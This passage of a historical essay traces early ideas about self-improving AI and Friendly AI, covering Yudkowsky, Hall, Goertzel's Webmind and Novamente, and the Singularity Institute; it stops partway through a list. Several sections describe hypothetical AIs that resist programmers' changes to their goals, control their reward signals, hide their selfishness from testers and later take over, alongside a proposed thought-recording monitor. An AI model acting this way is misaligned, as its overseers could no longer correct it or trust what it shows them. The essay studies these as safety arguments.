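In *Self-improving AI* (2007), the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall explains that many researchers dismissed the idea of a machine that improves itself without limit as the "bootstrap fallacy" because they had seen too many learning programs stop improving. Hall thought AM and EURISKO had come closest to such a machine, but they had stopped improving too.

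Hall asked whether there is a threshold above which this stops happening. There is one for computers. Once a machine has a few basic abilities, it can run any program that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. He called the corresponding threshold for learning "universality".

There are good reasons to doubt that it exists. Chimpanzees learn, but they will never build even a chimpanzee-level AI. People learn fast as children and then level off. Any learner also needs some bias about what to look for, and a bias that helps it learn one subject quickly tends to make it miss things in others.

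Hall found the best evidence for universality in the scientific community. Individual scientists forget, grow old and get stuck in their ways, but science as a whole seems able to learn without limit. When one scientist's bias is wrong, another's may be right. He concluded that universality is possible, and that the average person may fall just short of it. He argued that unlimited self-improvement would require a community of AIs, each as capable as a research scientist, and that any takeoff would therefore be slower than people feared. Hall was answering Vinge and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and did not mention Yudkowsky.

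Hall thought *r* in the calculation above would stay below 1 until there were many very capable AIs. Yudkowsky thought a single AI with less than human general intelligence might raise it to at least 1, if it had a sense for code. Hall agreed that a well-designed AI could probably program better than a person of similar ability, but he expected the first human-level AIs to be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers". Programming has since turned out to be one of the first things AI systems did well.

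The need for a community may not delay self-improvement for long. Hall assumed that ten years after the first human-level AI, hardware of the same price would run it a thousand times as fast. That hardware could presumably run a thousand copies at the original speed instead, though the copies would have to differ from one another or they would all get stuck in the same place.

His best example is also weak self-improvement in Yudkowsky's sense, because scientists' brains stay the same while their knowledge grows. It shows that progress can continue for centuries without a redesigned improver, but not how fast it would be with one.

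### Returns on thinking

Yudkowsky returned to the missing number eleven years after his paper, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), a technical report for the institute, by then called MIRI. He asked what return an AI would get from investing its intelligence in becoming more intelligent. He introduced the question with the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, at the University of Chicago in 1942.

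A neutron that splits a uranium atom releases more neutrons, which can split more atoms. The average number of new neutrons that result from each one is called *k*, and it plays the same part as *r*. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows exponentially if it is above 1. The physicist Enrico Fermi had calculated in advance which layer of uranium bricks would bring the pile's *k* above 1. He raised *k* to 1.0006 by slowly pulling out a rod that absorbed neutrons. The reaction doubled every two minutes until he shut it down after 28 minutes.

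The reaction grew that slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons come out late. Without them, *k* would have been 0.9946, and the reaction would have died out. If the prompt neutrons alone had brought *k* to 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. So a number just above 1 does not determine how quickly a process will grow. For an AI, the speed would depend largely on whether it could improve by rewriting its software or had to wait for someone to build a new chip factory.

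Yudkowsky described three possibilities:

- **Fizzle (*k* below 1).** Each further gain in ability takes exponentially more work. If a million units of work bring a return equal to the natural logarithm of a million, about 13.8, then reinvesting those 13.8 units raises the return by only about 0.00001. More intelligent AIs would hardly be worth building.
- **Combustion (*k* slightly above 1).** AI speeds up the whole economy, but no single system contributes more than a small part of the progress. He attributed roughly this view to Hanson, who had predicted that the economy might double every month to every year.
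- **Explosion (*k* well above 1, without delays).** One AI improves itself very quickly by rewriting its software or by buying or stealing computing power, and then invents technology that gives it still more.

In support of an intelligence explosion, he argued that evolution had not needed exponentially more effort for each step towards human intelligence, and that people had made all their discoveries without being able to enlarge or speed up their brains. He conceded that his summary of the evolutionary evidence was "incredibly oversimplified".

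Yudkowsky did not put a number on *k* for AI. Fermi could calculate when his pile would go critical because he understood uranium and neutrons, but Yudkowsky wrote that nobody understood thinking nearly that well. He hoped people could at least find out whether *k* was above or below 1. He proposed that each side write the returns it expected as equations, so that historical evidence could rule some of them out, and he left the rest as an open problem.

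## Creating Friendly AI, a safety design for a seed AI, 2001

An AI that can rewrite its own code can also rewrite the goals its programmers gave it. Yudkowsky's first full answer to this problem began as a supplement to his seed AI design, *Coding a Transhuman AI*. In September 2000 he paused work on the design to write a short paper called "Friendly AI". Eight months later the paper was 740 kilobytes long, more than twice the length of the rest of the design. Yudkowsky first circulated an "open commentary" version, then released the official version, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), on 15 June.

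A Friendly AI had to stay benevolent even after it became far more intelligent than its makers. *Creating Friendly AI* therefore ruled out any safeguard that relied on the AI being stupid or believing something false, because such a safeguard would eventually fail.

Yudkowsky planned for bad conditions, as a bridge engineer does. Someone cautiously forecasting a toll bridge's income would assume half the expected traffic, while a cautious engineer would design the bridge for ten times the expected amount, mostly fifteen-ton trucks. For his design, Yudkowsky assumed that the AI might reach superintelligence within weeks or hours, that nobody could switch it off, that it could hide its thoughts, and that its programmers had made basic philosophical mistakes.

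The last assumption, that the programmers would inevitably get some of the goals wrong, shaped the design most, because it meant the AI had to want its mistakes corrected. Yudkowsky thought this was the only problem unique to Friendly AI. In his view, teaching an AI what is Friendly was like teaching it anything else, and deciding what it should do was a small part of the work. As a working model, he proposed that the AI should respect people's "volition" by not causing pain, death or changes they had not chosen, and by trying to fulfil their requests.

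### One goal at the top

In Yudkowsky's design, Friendliness is the AI's only ultimate goal, or "supergoal". Every other goal is a subgoal, which has value only because the AI predicts that it will lead to Friendliness.

The AI uses these predictions to derive an event's value from the value of what it leads to. In his example, the AI rates the future at 23.75 if it does A and 8.94 if it does not, so doing A is worth the difference, 14.81. An event with an 83% chance of leading to A is worth 83% of that, or 12.29. If the AI learns something that cuts the value of A to 10.06, the value of the event falls to 8.35.

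Self-improvement gets its value in the same way. A more intelligent Friendly AI could help people more, so the AI wants to improve itself. If it predicts that a change would make it harm people, the change has no value and the AI does not want it. If a careless programmer made self-improvement an independent goal with a high priority, the AI would pursue it at people's expense. Yudkowsky similarly warned that a traffic controller that treats fast traffic as an end in itself might start running over pedestrians, because it had never considered that this was bad.

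The predictions can have exceptions. The AI might be 98% confident that fulfilling a user's request is Friendly, and later learn that requests from Saddam Hussein belong to the other 2%. It can correct a subgoal like fulfilling requests by learning more about the world, but a mistake in the definition of Friendliness itself would spread to everything the AI did.

### Why it would not rebel

Yudkowsky often spoke with people who expected any AI to develop human desires eventually. To show why he disagreed, he asked readers to imagine punching an AI in the nose. When a person is punched, their adrenaline rises and they clench their fists, because hitting back discouraged our ancestors' attackers. A young AI would have no such reflex. It might decide to stand somewhere else next time, or ask whether the punch was necessary and whether it should punch itself every so often.

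To invent retaliation, an AI that had been attacked would have to work out that the attack was deliberate, that the attacker saw it as an opponent, and that hitting back would change how people treated it later. Humans get all this from instincts that evolved over millions of years, and Yudkowsky argued that such complex instincts do not appear in source code by themselves. The same goes for selfishness. Natural selection works mainly on individuals, so human goals centre on the self, but an AI's goals need not. Resentment of low status and the urge to overthrow a chief come from a history of tribal politics that AIs do not share.

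His critics replied that an AI might find retaliation useful and build it in as a reflex. Yudkowsky answered that people need ready-made reactions because their brain cells are so slow. A computer running at two billion steps a second is fast enough to repeat the reasoning each time. A reflex would make it perhaps 1% faster, but would sometimes trigger retaliation that did harm. An AI that judged the reflex by its present goals would therefore reject it. It would also reject an endless supply of artificial pleasure, because that would not advance those goals.

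This argument gives good reason not to expect human motives in an AI, but little reason to expect the AI to be safe. The traffic controller, for example, kills pedestrians without resenting anyone. Yudkowsky himself pointed out that an AI certain of its goals has a reason to stop its programmers from changing them, which for the programmers would be much like a rebellion. He accepted that an AI might try to exterminate humanity, and guaranteed only that it would not make "self-justifying speeches" about it.

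The argument also depends on how people build the AI. Yudkowsky did not plan to evolve one, and thought that even directed evolution need not produce selfishness. But he noted that a fairly stupid AI might copy retaliation from human literature. This exception matters if an AI learns most of what it knows from human writing.

Yudkowsky expected a Friendly AI to help build safeguards against its own failure, since it would have no selfish reason to resist them. He criticised the "adversarial attitude" of programmers who think in terms of controlling an AI. The most thorough safeguard he considered was a "flight recorder" that would let programmers reconstruct the AI's whole history, but checking all of it would take as much computing power as the AI had used since it began. A less demanding version would write summaries of the AI's thoughts to a record it could not alter, so that a plan to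 hide something would show up before the AI could carry it out. He acknowledged that this would work only if the plan was visible in the summaries and people could recognise it.

### Goals as guesses

Yudkowsky illustrated the problem of a mistaken supergoal with a story. A programmer tells an AI to "Love thy mommy and daddy", and the AI sets out to turn the universe into copies of the programmer. The programmer protests, but the AI will not revise its goal, because revising it would lead to fewer copies.

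Suppose an AI has three goals and its programmers want to remove one. The AI's future self will pursue all three if it stops them but only two if it lets them, so stopping them is better by its current goals.

An obvious fix is to make the programmer's satisfaction with the AI's goals the real goal. In the story, the AI then offers to rewire the programmer's brain to maximize that satisfaction.

Yudkowsky's own solution was "external reference semantics", in which the AI treats its description of Friendliness as a guess about something outside itself. It cannot make its task easier by rewriting the description, because that would not change the thing described. It also has no reason to defend the description against correction. The programmers know something about Friendliness, so what they say is evidence, which the AI can weigh using Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities given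 new evidence.

In one example, the AI is 90% confident that an action, X, is Friendly. It imagines 100,000 possible worlds and considers what the programmers would say in each:

| What the programmers say | Worlds where X is Friendly | Worlds where X is not | Chance that X is Friendly, given what they say |
|---|---|---|---|
| "X is Friendly" | 72,000 | 100 | 99.86% |
| "X is unFriendly" | 9 | 9,000 | 0.10% |
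| Nothing | 17,991 | 900 | 95.24% |

A single objection is enough to reverse the AI's opinion, mainly because the AI expects its programmers to condemn a Friendly action only once in 10,000 times (the 9 in the second row). If it expected this once in 100 times, their objection would still leave a 9% chance that X was Friendly.

Uncertainty also gives the AI a reason to ask questions. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, it has a 90% chance of choosing correctly if it asks and a 50% chance if it does not. In the last version of the story, the AI reasons that a ten-second delay does far less harm than obliterating the American Midwest by mistake, so it checks with the programmer first.

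Yudkowsky warned that merely attaching probabilities to goals would not achieve this. If certain signals raise or lower the probabilities, a badly designed AI may treat the signals as its real goal and try to control them. Another difficulty is that the AI accepts correction because it is unsure, so it would have little reason to keep accepting it if it became almost certain of a wrong description.

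The AI's trust in the programmers is also partly circular, since they are the ones who tell it they are reliable. Yudkowsky saw this and answered that the AI could check how often they were right. If 95 out of 100 statements made with 95% confidence turn out to be true, the trust is justified. He therefore told programmers never to exaggerate, because an AI that found their "99% certain" statements true only 80% of the time would learn to treat them as 80% certain. A deliberate lie about something basic could be much worse, because the AI might stop believing nearly everything they had taught it, including the methods it would use to detect further lies.

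### Questioning the cause of a goal

External reference semantics does not specify what the AI should do if the goal system itself is flawed. For such cases, Yudkowsky proposed "causal validity semantics", in which the AI examines what caused it to have its goals and judges whether those causes were legitimate.

Suppose a programmer writes a rule against harming people, and radiation then flips one bit in the computer's memory and reverses the rule. An AI that just obeyed its code would follow the reversed rule, but one with causal validity semantics could trace the rule back, find that the change had nothing to do with the programmer's intentions, and restore the original.

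In the version of the story with this mechanism, the AI gives up its plan when the programmer objects. It reasons that his words matter only because they are usually close to what an ideal, well-meaning person would want, and that he has probably learned something since he gave the first instruction. By then, it has already transformed the Midwest. The mechanism makes the AI willing to accept a correction but does not make it ask before it acts.

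Yudkowsky also expected causal validity to let the AI accept better goals. It would not oppose a later version of itself whose goals had changed for a valid reason, but would oppose one whose goals had changed through a malfunction. It might even adopt a better theory of Friendliness than its programmers had.

All this depends on knowing which causes are valid. Programmers' prejudices also help cause the goals they write down. If the AI accepts every intention, it will inherit those prejudices. To reject them, it needs a standard that does not come from the programmers alone.

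### Where moral judgements come from

Yudkowsky looked for this standard in the causes of human moral judgements, which he called "shapers". Under "shaper/anchor semantics", the AI would study why its programmers gave the answers they did and use what it found to answer questions they had never considered.

The first example in *Creating Friendly AI* is a traffic AI whose programmers tell it, separately for each of several thousand vehicles, to get the vehicle to its destination at 40 miles per hour. A falling refrigerator hits all the programmers before they reach vehicle 4,145. The AI can still guess that the speed for this vehicle should be 40, because thousands of identical instructions probably have a common cause. If a programmer had instead recommended 39 for this vehicle, with a confidence of only 0.001%, the AI would still favour 40, which makes it very slightly independent of what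 its programmers say.

The second example concerns fairness. Suppose someone proposes that the wishes of people whose surnames end in "p" should count half as much as everyone else's. Most people would reject this at once because they see no reason for the distinction. An AI that understood why could reject other arbitrary distinctions without a separate instruction for each.

Yudkowsky hoped that the process would lead different teams to much the same AI, whatever mistakes they made at the start. He imagined a planet where two parties fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both want fewer accidents, so the facts about accidents could settle the dispute. He argued that even a moral relativist relies partly on testable beliefs, but admitted that he could not think of any interesting real issue that people had argued entirely on factual grounds. If two people agree on every fact and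 still want different things, the AI has to decide whose judgement to follow or how to combine the two.

### Guidelines, readers and a date

The book was the background to a much shorter document, the institute's "Guidelines on Friendly AI" of June 2001. Its recommendations to AI developers included features that Yudkowsky thought they might soon need to build in so that they could add the rest of the design later. One was causal validity semantics, and others concerned changes to the AI's supergoal and the programmers' intentions.

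The early praise came from people who already took the subject seriously. Goertzel, then chief technology officer of the AI company Webmind, called the book the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in many years. Drexler said the institute had made a start on one of the "greatest remaining blank spots" in people's idea of the future. Both endorsements appear at the front of the book. The technology website KurzweilAI.net had published the institute's short introduction, *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), on 3 May, six weeks before the launch. It begins with the hostile machines of *The Matrix* and *Terminator*, which most readers presumably had in mind.

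The institute expected to need the design soon. In 2001 it estimated that its "final-stage AI" would "reach transhumanity", or surpass human intelligence, between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010, but called this "only a guess". *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022) quotes it as one of several overconfident forecasts, which Garfinkel says he chose because they were poor. The dates match those Yudkowsky gave the Extropians in January 2001, but it is uncertain which of the institute's documents contained the guess. The section on seed AI in *Creating Friendly AI* gives no date. The term "final-stage" suggests that the guess came from a description of the institute's own three-stage project.

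Safety was then one component of a machine that the institute meant to build. Yudkowsky took the design for the rest of the machine from *General Intelligence and Seed AI* and discussed which safeguards the institute could afford. He wrote that it might dream of eventually paying for a flight recorder but probably would not have the money "from Day One". He later rejected the safety design.

### Hibbard's criticism

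Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, published his first paper on intelligent machines in February 2001. On 9 May 2003 he posted *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (Hibbard, 2003) to the SL4 list and another list about AI. It made four objections, and Yudkowsky answered them all within about a day.

Hibbard's first objection was political. *Creating Friendly AI* opposed regulation on the grounds that Congress would produce unworkable rules and that the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who were the most likely to get Friendliness right. Hibbard replied that the most powerful AIs would run on five-billion-dollar computers, not the five-thousand-dollar machines on researchers' desks. He thought the companies and governments that owned them, rather than the researchers, would choose the AIs' values, namely profit and power.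 In his view, only a public movement and a regulatory agency could make them protect everyone's interests.

Yudkowsky thought there was "nothing to fight over", because anyone who could give an AI a chosen set of values could give it values that represented humanity. He believed that people who tried to build one for profit or power would lack the understanding to make it work, and that they might destroy the world by accident but would not end up ruling it.

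In Yudkowsky's view, Hibbard imagined many AIs improving at about the same rate, with values that owners could easily choose and officials could inspect. Yudkowsky himself imagined a first AI that suddenly far surpassed everyone else, and whose values were very hard to get right. His answer is reasonable for that case, up to a point, but he also claimed that nobody with the necessary skill would use it for something "small and mean", which is a hope about people's characters. Hibbard was right that the most powerful systems would run on very expensive computers owned by large organisations.

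Hibbard's second objection was that the guidelines required the AI to care about what was "valid", "good" or "mistaken" without rigorously defining these words. Yudkowsky replied, "Yes, I know." He called the book "confessedly incomplete", and said that a working theory would have to describe everything in terms of physical things, the AI's sensory information and computations it knew how to perform. He also wrote that no guidelines of his could make a project safe unless its researchers understood the subject well enough to have written them themselves. This left the 2001 guidelines with little practical use for other projects, though the institute had written them for AI developers.

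The third objection concerned the AI's early development. Hibbard pointed out that the book's definition of Friendliness requires the AI to know most of humanity well enough to separate what all minds share from what varies between them, which only a superintelligence could do. Until then, the AI would learn from values its programmers chose, and a company could choose whatever values suited it. Yudkowsky answered that an AI at that stage should not be acting in the real world. If it had to, it should do what the programmer said, perhaps with a right of veto. He agreed that the theory would be unfinished until someone had specified how to teach the AI.

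Hibbard argued that intelligence needed experience and reinforcement learning, or learning from reward, as well as Bayesian reasoning. Yudkowsky said that reinforcement follows from Bayesian reasoning. In *Creating Friendly AI* he had described an AI whose goal is to make a loud noise and which notices that lightning flashes come before thunder. It knows that its monitor can brighten the room, so it has a reason to try flashing the screen. If no thunder follows, it should consider it less likely that flashes cause noise, and so place less value on flashing the screen. This works like reward and punishment, but it assumes that the AI can already pick out flashes and noises from its raw data and form sensible hypotheses about them.

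Hibbard drafted an enforceable regulation for safe AI at the institute's request. He kept working on the subject and became a research associate at the institute in December 2012.

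## Webmind, Novamente and Adaptive AI, 1997–2008

As chief technology officer of Webmind, Goertzel endorsed Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI*, but the company had collapsed by the time the official version came out. Webmind had employed up to 130 people, compared with the Singularity Institute's one full-time employee, and had written 750,000 lines of code for a program that was eventually supposed to rewrite itself.

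### A network of agents

Goertzel had been a professor of mathematics, psychology and computer science, and had spent years on a theory he called the "psynet model". In this theory, a mind is a population of small agents that look for patterns in the world and in one another, and that create, change and delete one another. In 1997 he and Lisa Pazer, a former Wall Street strategist, founded Intelligenesis, later renamed Webmind, to build such a mind.

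The agents shared one network of knowledge. As Goertzel (2001), in *Webmind*, explains, the network consisted of nodes, which could represent concepts, goals or procedures, and links, which represented the relations between them. Combining his description with one of his examples, about birds, shows how the agents were meant to work together:

1. Webmind reads a text about birds, and the node for "bird" becomes important. Important nodes get more of the computer's time.
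2. Some of this importance spreads along links to related nodes, such as "flying object".
3. Agents called "wanderers" move around the network, compare pairs of nodes and add links between them.
4. A reasoning process combines "birds fly" with "flying objects can fall" and adds a new link, "birds can fall".
5. Other processes merge or split nodes to make new concepts, and the system deletes whatever has not been useful.

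Goertzel thought a mind needs reasoning largely because it has to forget. A system with unlimited memory and experience could look up its past observations, such as the birds it had seen fall. Webmind would keep general rules, discard most of the observations behind them, and work out the rest by reasoning.

In an early trade-press report, Rogers repeated the company's description of Webmind as a continuously evolving semantic network. Yudkowsky later complained that the labels in such networks are empty. Goertzel's team had already run into a version of this problem when Webmind failed to learn language well from texts alone. The team planned to raise a "Baby Webmind" in a simple world of computer files, where it could act and talk to people about what it was doing. For instance, it would understand moving house by analogy with moving a file to another directory. The team had not got this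 working when the company closed.

### How Webmind was to rewrite itself

Goertzel put self-modification near the end of the project. Version 1.0 would hold simple conversations and adjust its own settings, and version 2.0 would understand its own source code. The programmers would first teach the system about algorithms and let it practise on small programs. They would then show it its own code using a tool, developed by friends of Goertzel's, that turned a Java program into a map of the states the program could pass through.

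The system would then improve its code by "schema learning". A schema is a procedure stored in the network. If Webmind was failing to achieve an important goal, it would take procedures that had worked in similar situations, mutate and recombine them, and use reasoning to estimate which results might succeed. Since Webmind was itself one very large procedure, it could in principle modify itself in the same way.

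But self-improvement depended on schema learning, which needed more computing power than almost anything else the program did. This was the part of the design that the company was least able to run, and Goertzel hoped to spread the work over thousands or even millions of computers on the internet.

Webmind never got that far. The team completed version 0.5, the first to combine all the modules, at the start of 2001. In *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams*, his account of the company's end, Goertzel (2001) calls it "hundreds of times too slow to even seriously teach it". It was also too slow for the team to run enough experiments to find good values for its hundreds of interacting settings. One of the company's Brazilian engineers, rather than Webmind itself, then rewrote the core of the program in about 5,000 lines of C, which may have been a large improvement.

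In October 2000, Goertzel thought that Webminds might be able to rewrite their own Java code "in a decade or so". By the following spring, he expected to finish version 1.0 within 9 to 24 months of finding new funding and to add self-rewriting a couple of years later, for a total of three or four years. Version 0.5 did little to justify such a shortened estimate.

In the same October post, he wrote that he had no big concerns about an AI becoming evil for reasons of its own, because Webminds would grow up serving people rather than competing with predators. He worried more about evil people using AI. He also expected trouble between Webminds. A programmer could make a Webmind compassionate by having its happiness rise when others were happy, but a single selfish Webmind could then exploit all the rest. The others would have to recognise it and refuse to deal with it, but he expected selfish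 Webminds to learn to hide the signs.

Baby Webmind's happiness was also to rise whenever a user clicked a reward button. *Creating Friendly AI* warned that an AI might try to control such a signal. Goertzel planned to change the definition of happiness by hand as the system matured, and eventually to automate the changes.

### The collapse

Pazer's family gave the company its first money in early 1998, enough for a few months. An article in the *Wall Street Journal* brought in wealthy readers, and a loan from a friend kept the company running until its first venture capital arrived in 1999. One of the venture capitalists told people it was "the best cocktail party investment you'll ever see", because they would either get rich or be able to say they had been in on an interesting swindle.

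In April 1999 Intelligenesis announced a new chief executive, the former derivatives trader Andy Siciliano, and said it had more than 50 staff. The company would concentrate on financial applications while continuing to develop the AI. It had a program that predicted markets partly from the news. Goertzel says the program worked well, but he found it almost impossible to convince buyers that it did. The next main product sorted documents into categories and won a few customers. Neither product ran on the full AI, which about 45 or 50 people worked on at its peak and which brought in no revenue.

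Webmind ran out of money as the internet boom ended. An overseas media company withdrew from a planned investment after eight months of negotiation. Part of a replacement deal fell through when a scandal about one of the investors reached the news. Many of the internet companies that might have bought the software were laying off staff. Webmind closed on 2 April 2001. The company announced that it would very probably file for bankruptcy in mid-April, and that it had scheduled the AI for completion in mid-2002.

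Goertzel blamed bad luck, weak marketing and the lack of a product that was easy to sell. He also wished he had raised five years' funding at the start. The notice supports his account of the bankruptcy, though it comes from his own company. Neither source is good evidence for his belief that the AI was three-quarters finished. He had thought the team was close to its goal in 1999, shortly before it had to rewrite the core of the system from scratch. He thought so again at the end of 2000, shortly before version 0.5 turned out to be too slow. The company failed for lack of money, but it had not shown that the design would have worked with more funding.

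### Novamente and OpenCog

Some of the staff kept working without pay. In June 2001 Goertzel and about a dozen former colleagues were looking for investors in Cognitive Bioscience, a company that would use their AI technology to analyse data about genes. The attempt to build a general intelligence continued under the name Novamente.

In *New Novamente team members sought*, posted to the SL4 list on 28 February 2002, Goertzel (2002) wrote that Novamente was meant to be a seed AI capable of a "hard takeoff", a rapid rise to superhuman intelligence. He had eight people, an unpublished 300-page design and no money for new salaries, but volunteers would receive shares in the company. He named Yudkowsky, Peter Voss and Shane Legg, who had worked at Webmind and later co-founded DeepMind, as heading in roughly the same direction. He thought Novamente was considerably further along than any of their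 projects.

Novamente kept Webmind's nodes and links, and its combination of reasoning with simulated evolution. The team changed how the system scheduled work, used memory, and related facts to procedures. They wrote the new version mostly in C and had implemented about 20% of it. It could do some useful data mining but, Goertzel wrote, not much that resembled real AI. He also said they had rethought their approach from scratch. A year earlier, he had believed only a quarter of the work remained.

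He estimated that the team would need another three to five years to finish and test the system, or one to two years with five or ten more good people. The longer estimate ran out in 2007. In 2006, he had given a talk called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity". The New Atlantis (2009) reported from a conference three years after the talk that he now put the remaining time at seven years, and that the original ten had assumed people "really tried".

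The commercial work went better. According to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Dr. Ben Goertzel*, a related company, Biomind, licensed its data-analysis software to American government health agencies, while Novamente worked on software for answering questions in ordinary language. In the interview *Ben Goertzel*, Goertzel argued that most earlier attempts at general AI had failed for purely conceptual reasons, not because of hardware or funding, although he had explained Webmind's failure very differently.

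In 2002 Ben Goertzel refused to make Novamente open-source, because investors disliked open source and managing volunteers would take too much time. He added that enough money might change the team's mind. In 2008 part of the code became the basis of OpenCog, an open-source project supported by a grant from the Singularity Institute. He was still leading OpenCog and running Novamente and Biomind when Dambrot interviewed him for *Dr. Ben Goertzel on Artificial General Intelligence, Transhumanism and Open Source* (2011). There is no sign that Novamente had rewritten its own code to become more intelligent, the step that was supposed to start the takeoff.

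### Adaptive AI

Adaptive AI is much less well documented. Voss, an entrepreneur, founded it in 2001 to build a general intelligence that would learn its concepts from experience instead of from facts typed in by programmers. Nothing suggests that the system ever redesigned itself. The technology eventually went into SmartAction, a business that automated telephone calls for companies.

Goertzel quotes Voss's estimate that 80% of AI researchers did not believe in general intelligence, 80% of the rest thought it impossible or very distant, 80% of those left were working on narrow problems, and 80% of the remainder had the wrong ideas. That leaves one researcher in 625, and Voss thought nearly all of these lacked the resources they needed.

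### Whether to build first

From 2000 onwards, Goertzel and Yudkowsky argued about whether to build an AI first and learn from experience how to make it safe. At first they disagreed mainly about how quickly an AI would become more intelligent. In October 2000, Yudkowsky wrote that Goertzel seemed to imagine an AI that improved slowly and took part in a human economy. He hoped to persuade Goertzel that the rise would be very fast, or at least that it made sense to design for that case. Goertzel still expected it to take years, which would give the programmers time to notice mistakes.

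Yudkowsky and Goertzel also disagreed about what a young AI would find easy. In June 2002 Yudkowsky argued that it would understand source code long before human language, because it could experiment freely with code and would not need to know anything about the outside world. Goertzel replied that programming takes complex reasoning, which is why most people can't do it, while most everyday sentences are simple. If he was right, people would be able to talk with an AI and teach it long before it could make major changes to its own design.

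His main objection to Friendly AI was that the AI's concept of Friendliness might drift. In *Novamente goal system*, Goertzel (March 2002) explained that he could give Novamente a goal called "MaximizeFriendliness" and make it dominate the others. But if the AI made a small mistake while modifying itself and became slightly worse at judging what is Friendly, it would use this poorer judgement to guide the next modification, and the errors might accumulate. An instruction never to change the concept would not help much, because the meaning of each concept in the network depends on its links to all the others. He thought the AI might keep a human idea of Friendliness only by spending its time with friendly humans, as people in the same culture keep one another's concepts in line. He admitted that this might not work either.

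In May he compared the problem to forecasting the weather, where plausible arguments about stability had turned out to be wrong. He suspected that the real study of AI goals would begin only when researchers could experiment on AIs about as intelligent as chimpanzees. Yudkowsky answered that a Friendly AI would be a mind making choices, not a weather system, and that anyone who saw its development as random drift would miss the forces that kept it on course. This doesn't fully answer the objection, since an AI whose idea of Friendliness has already shifted will use the shifted idea to make its choices. *Creating Friendly AI* gives a better reply by proposing that the AI treat its idea of Friendliness as a guess and keep looking for errors in it.

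In an essay that month, Goertzel (2002) added that Friendliness was the wrong kind of goal to put at the top. He believed that complex minds naturally place abstract ideas above concrete ones, and "be good to humans" is quite concrete, so a self-modifying AI would tend to overturn it. He preferred very general values, which he thought were more likely to last, but these would protect people less. As he pointed out, an AI that values life in general might treat valuing human life as one specific rule among others, like valuing cows. Yudkowsky had read the Novamente manuscript by then, and his first response, *Ben's _Thoughts on AI Morality_* (Yudkowsky, 2002), singled out the point about abstraction as new to their discussions.

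The argument reached its peak on another email list in early 2003. Goertzel said he was not sure that an informal understanding of AI morality would be enough. He expected to learn by experimenting whether builders needed a systematic theory, and he doubted that anyone yet knew enough to write one.

Yudkowsky replied that experience might not reveal the mistake in time. He imagined a programmer who believes that all morality rests on rational self-interest, and so builds a completely selfish AI. While the AI is weak, it depends on the programmer, so it cooperates out of self-interest, as the theory predicts. Once it is intelligent enough to see that it no longer needs people, it has reason to hide this, so every test still confirms the theory. It then offers to design a profitable new antibiotic if it may experiment with proteins, and uses the opportunity to take over.

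This is a serious objection to learning safety entirely by experiment, because a good result in a weak AI may have a different cause from the one the programmer assumes. It does not show that experiments are useless, or that most designs would fail in this way. Yudkowsky also made a stronger claim, that an AI's morality had no significant chance of going right by accident, but he based it on a theory he had not published and said would take a book to explain. Goertzel could reasonably refuse to stop work because of an unpublished theory. But he also thought it very likely that a Friendliness goal would not survive self-modification, and he had only a tentative idea of how to address this. As a test, Yudkowsky had asked him to spot how his own approach would lead to disaster if he applied it to AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal AI. Goertzel replied that he had no time to think hard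 about it that week, partly because he had to leave for a meeting about funding. He returned to the dispute in 2010, in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea*.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's 2008 blog post *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* raised two further difficulties with putting theory first. Someone who tries to solve Friendliness without a concrete AI design will probably overlook something important. The solution will also probably take longer to find than the first powerful AI takes to build, so if one group waits for the solution, a less careful group may build that AI first.

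## Why the institute stopped building, 2002–2005

In early 2003 Yudkowsky warned Goertzel that experience might reveal a mistake too late. He had recently drawn the same conclusion about his own plans, and by his later account he realised in late 2002 that he was not ready to build an AI. The Singularity Institute had no half-finished AI to abandon, and work on Flare had probably ended already. In 2001 the institute mainly needed money and staff to start building. By 2004 it also required a theory of how to make the AI safe before it would begin.

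### The record from 2002 to 2004

On 1 October 2002 the institute relaunched its website with a dozen short introductions to its ideas, including one to seed AI. *Major site upgrade at singinst.org* (Yudkowsky, 2002) also announced a new page called "Why Small Donations Matter".

Five weeks later, Brian Atkins told the mailing list that he and Sabine, who paid Yudkowsky's salary, could no longer support the institute because of personal financial problems. He stressed that they still believed in it and said that its plans should not change. Yudkowsky (2002) wrote in *Finding new support for SIAI Research Fellowship* that his fellowship had paid $24,000 a year and that the Atkinses had also let him live rent-free on property they owned. Another donor had given enough for four more months. After that he would live on his savings and then, if necessary, look for a job that left him some energy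 for the work. He said he would consider that a failure, because he thought nobody could realistically do the work part-time.

In the same message he named two "attainable first steps" that still needed a lot of work: building a movement and developing as much of the theory of Friendly AI as possible in advance. He did not mention a decision to postpone the AI.

On 9 December Yudkowsky wrote that he would like to see research organisations try to enhance human intelligence, and would give them his ideas if somebody put up at least $100 million a year. He said he was working on AI because nobody was funding human enhancement and computers kept getting faster. A reader who quoted the post in 2008, in the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, could not tell whether it came before or after Yudkowsky's change of mind.

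Yudkowsky posted an update to the SL4 list on 30 April 2003. According to Timelines, he wrote that the institute needed an executive director and "extremely bright programmers", and that he hoped to attract the programmers by writing a book on rationality. Ten days later, in his reply to Hibbard's critique, he agreed that it was "alarming" that he did not yet have a full specification of how one moral system could build a better one. He also worried that somebody with enough computing power might produce an AI by brute force, without understanding it, and that this method would not make the AI Friendly.

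By May 2004 the institute had a formal policy not to start any project that might threaten humanity's existence until someone had proved that the net result would be good for everyone (Emerson, 2004). Emerson wrote in *The SIAI Voice*, the institute's first bulletin, that the institute was "not yet ready to start building Friendly AI" but was close enough to begin forming the team. The team had two confirmed members, of whom Emerson named only Yudkowsky.

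Emerson referred other candidates to a web page called "So You Want To Be A Seed AI Programmer", which warned that even the best programmers in the world might not be good enough. The page also said the work would probably be in Java, which some later readers found comically ordinary. Yudkowsky explained years afterwards that he had expected to start coding within a few years and had thought Java would be the safest choice by then. He still planned to build the AI, but later and with better people.

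### Why a smarter mind might not be a better one

In his teens Yudkowsky had thought that an AI would not need a safety design at all. As he later reconstructed it, his argument went roughly like this:

1. Either some things really are right and others wrong, or nothing is.
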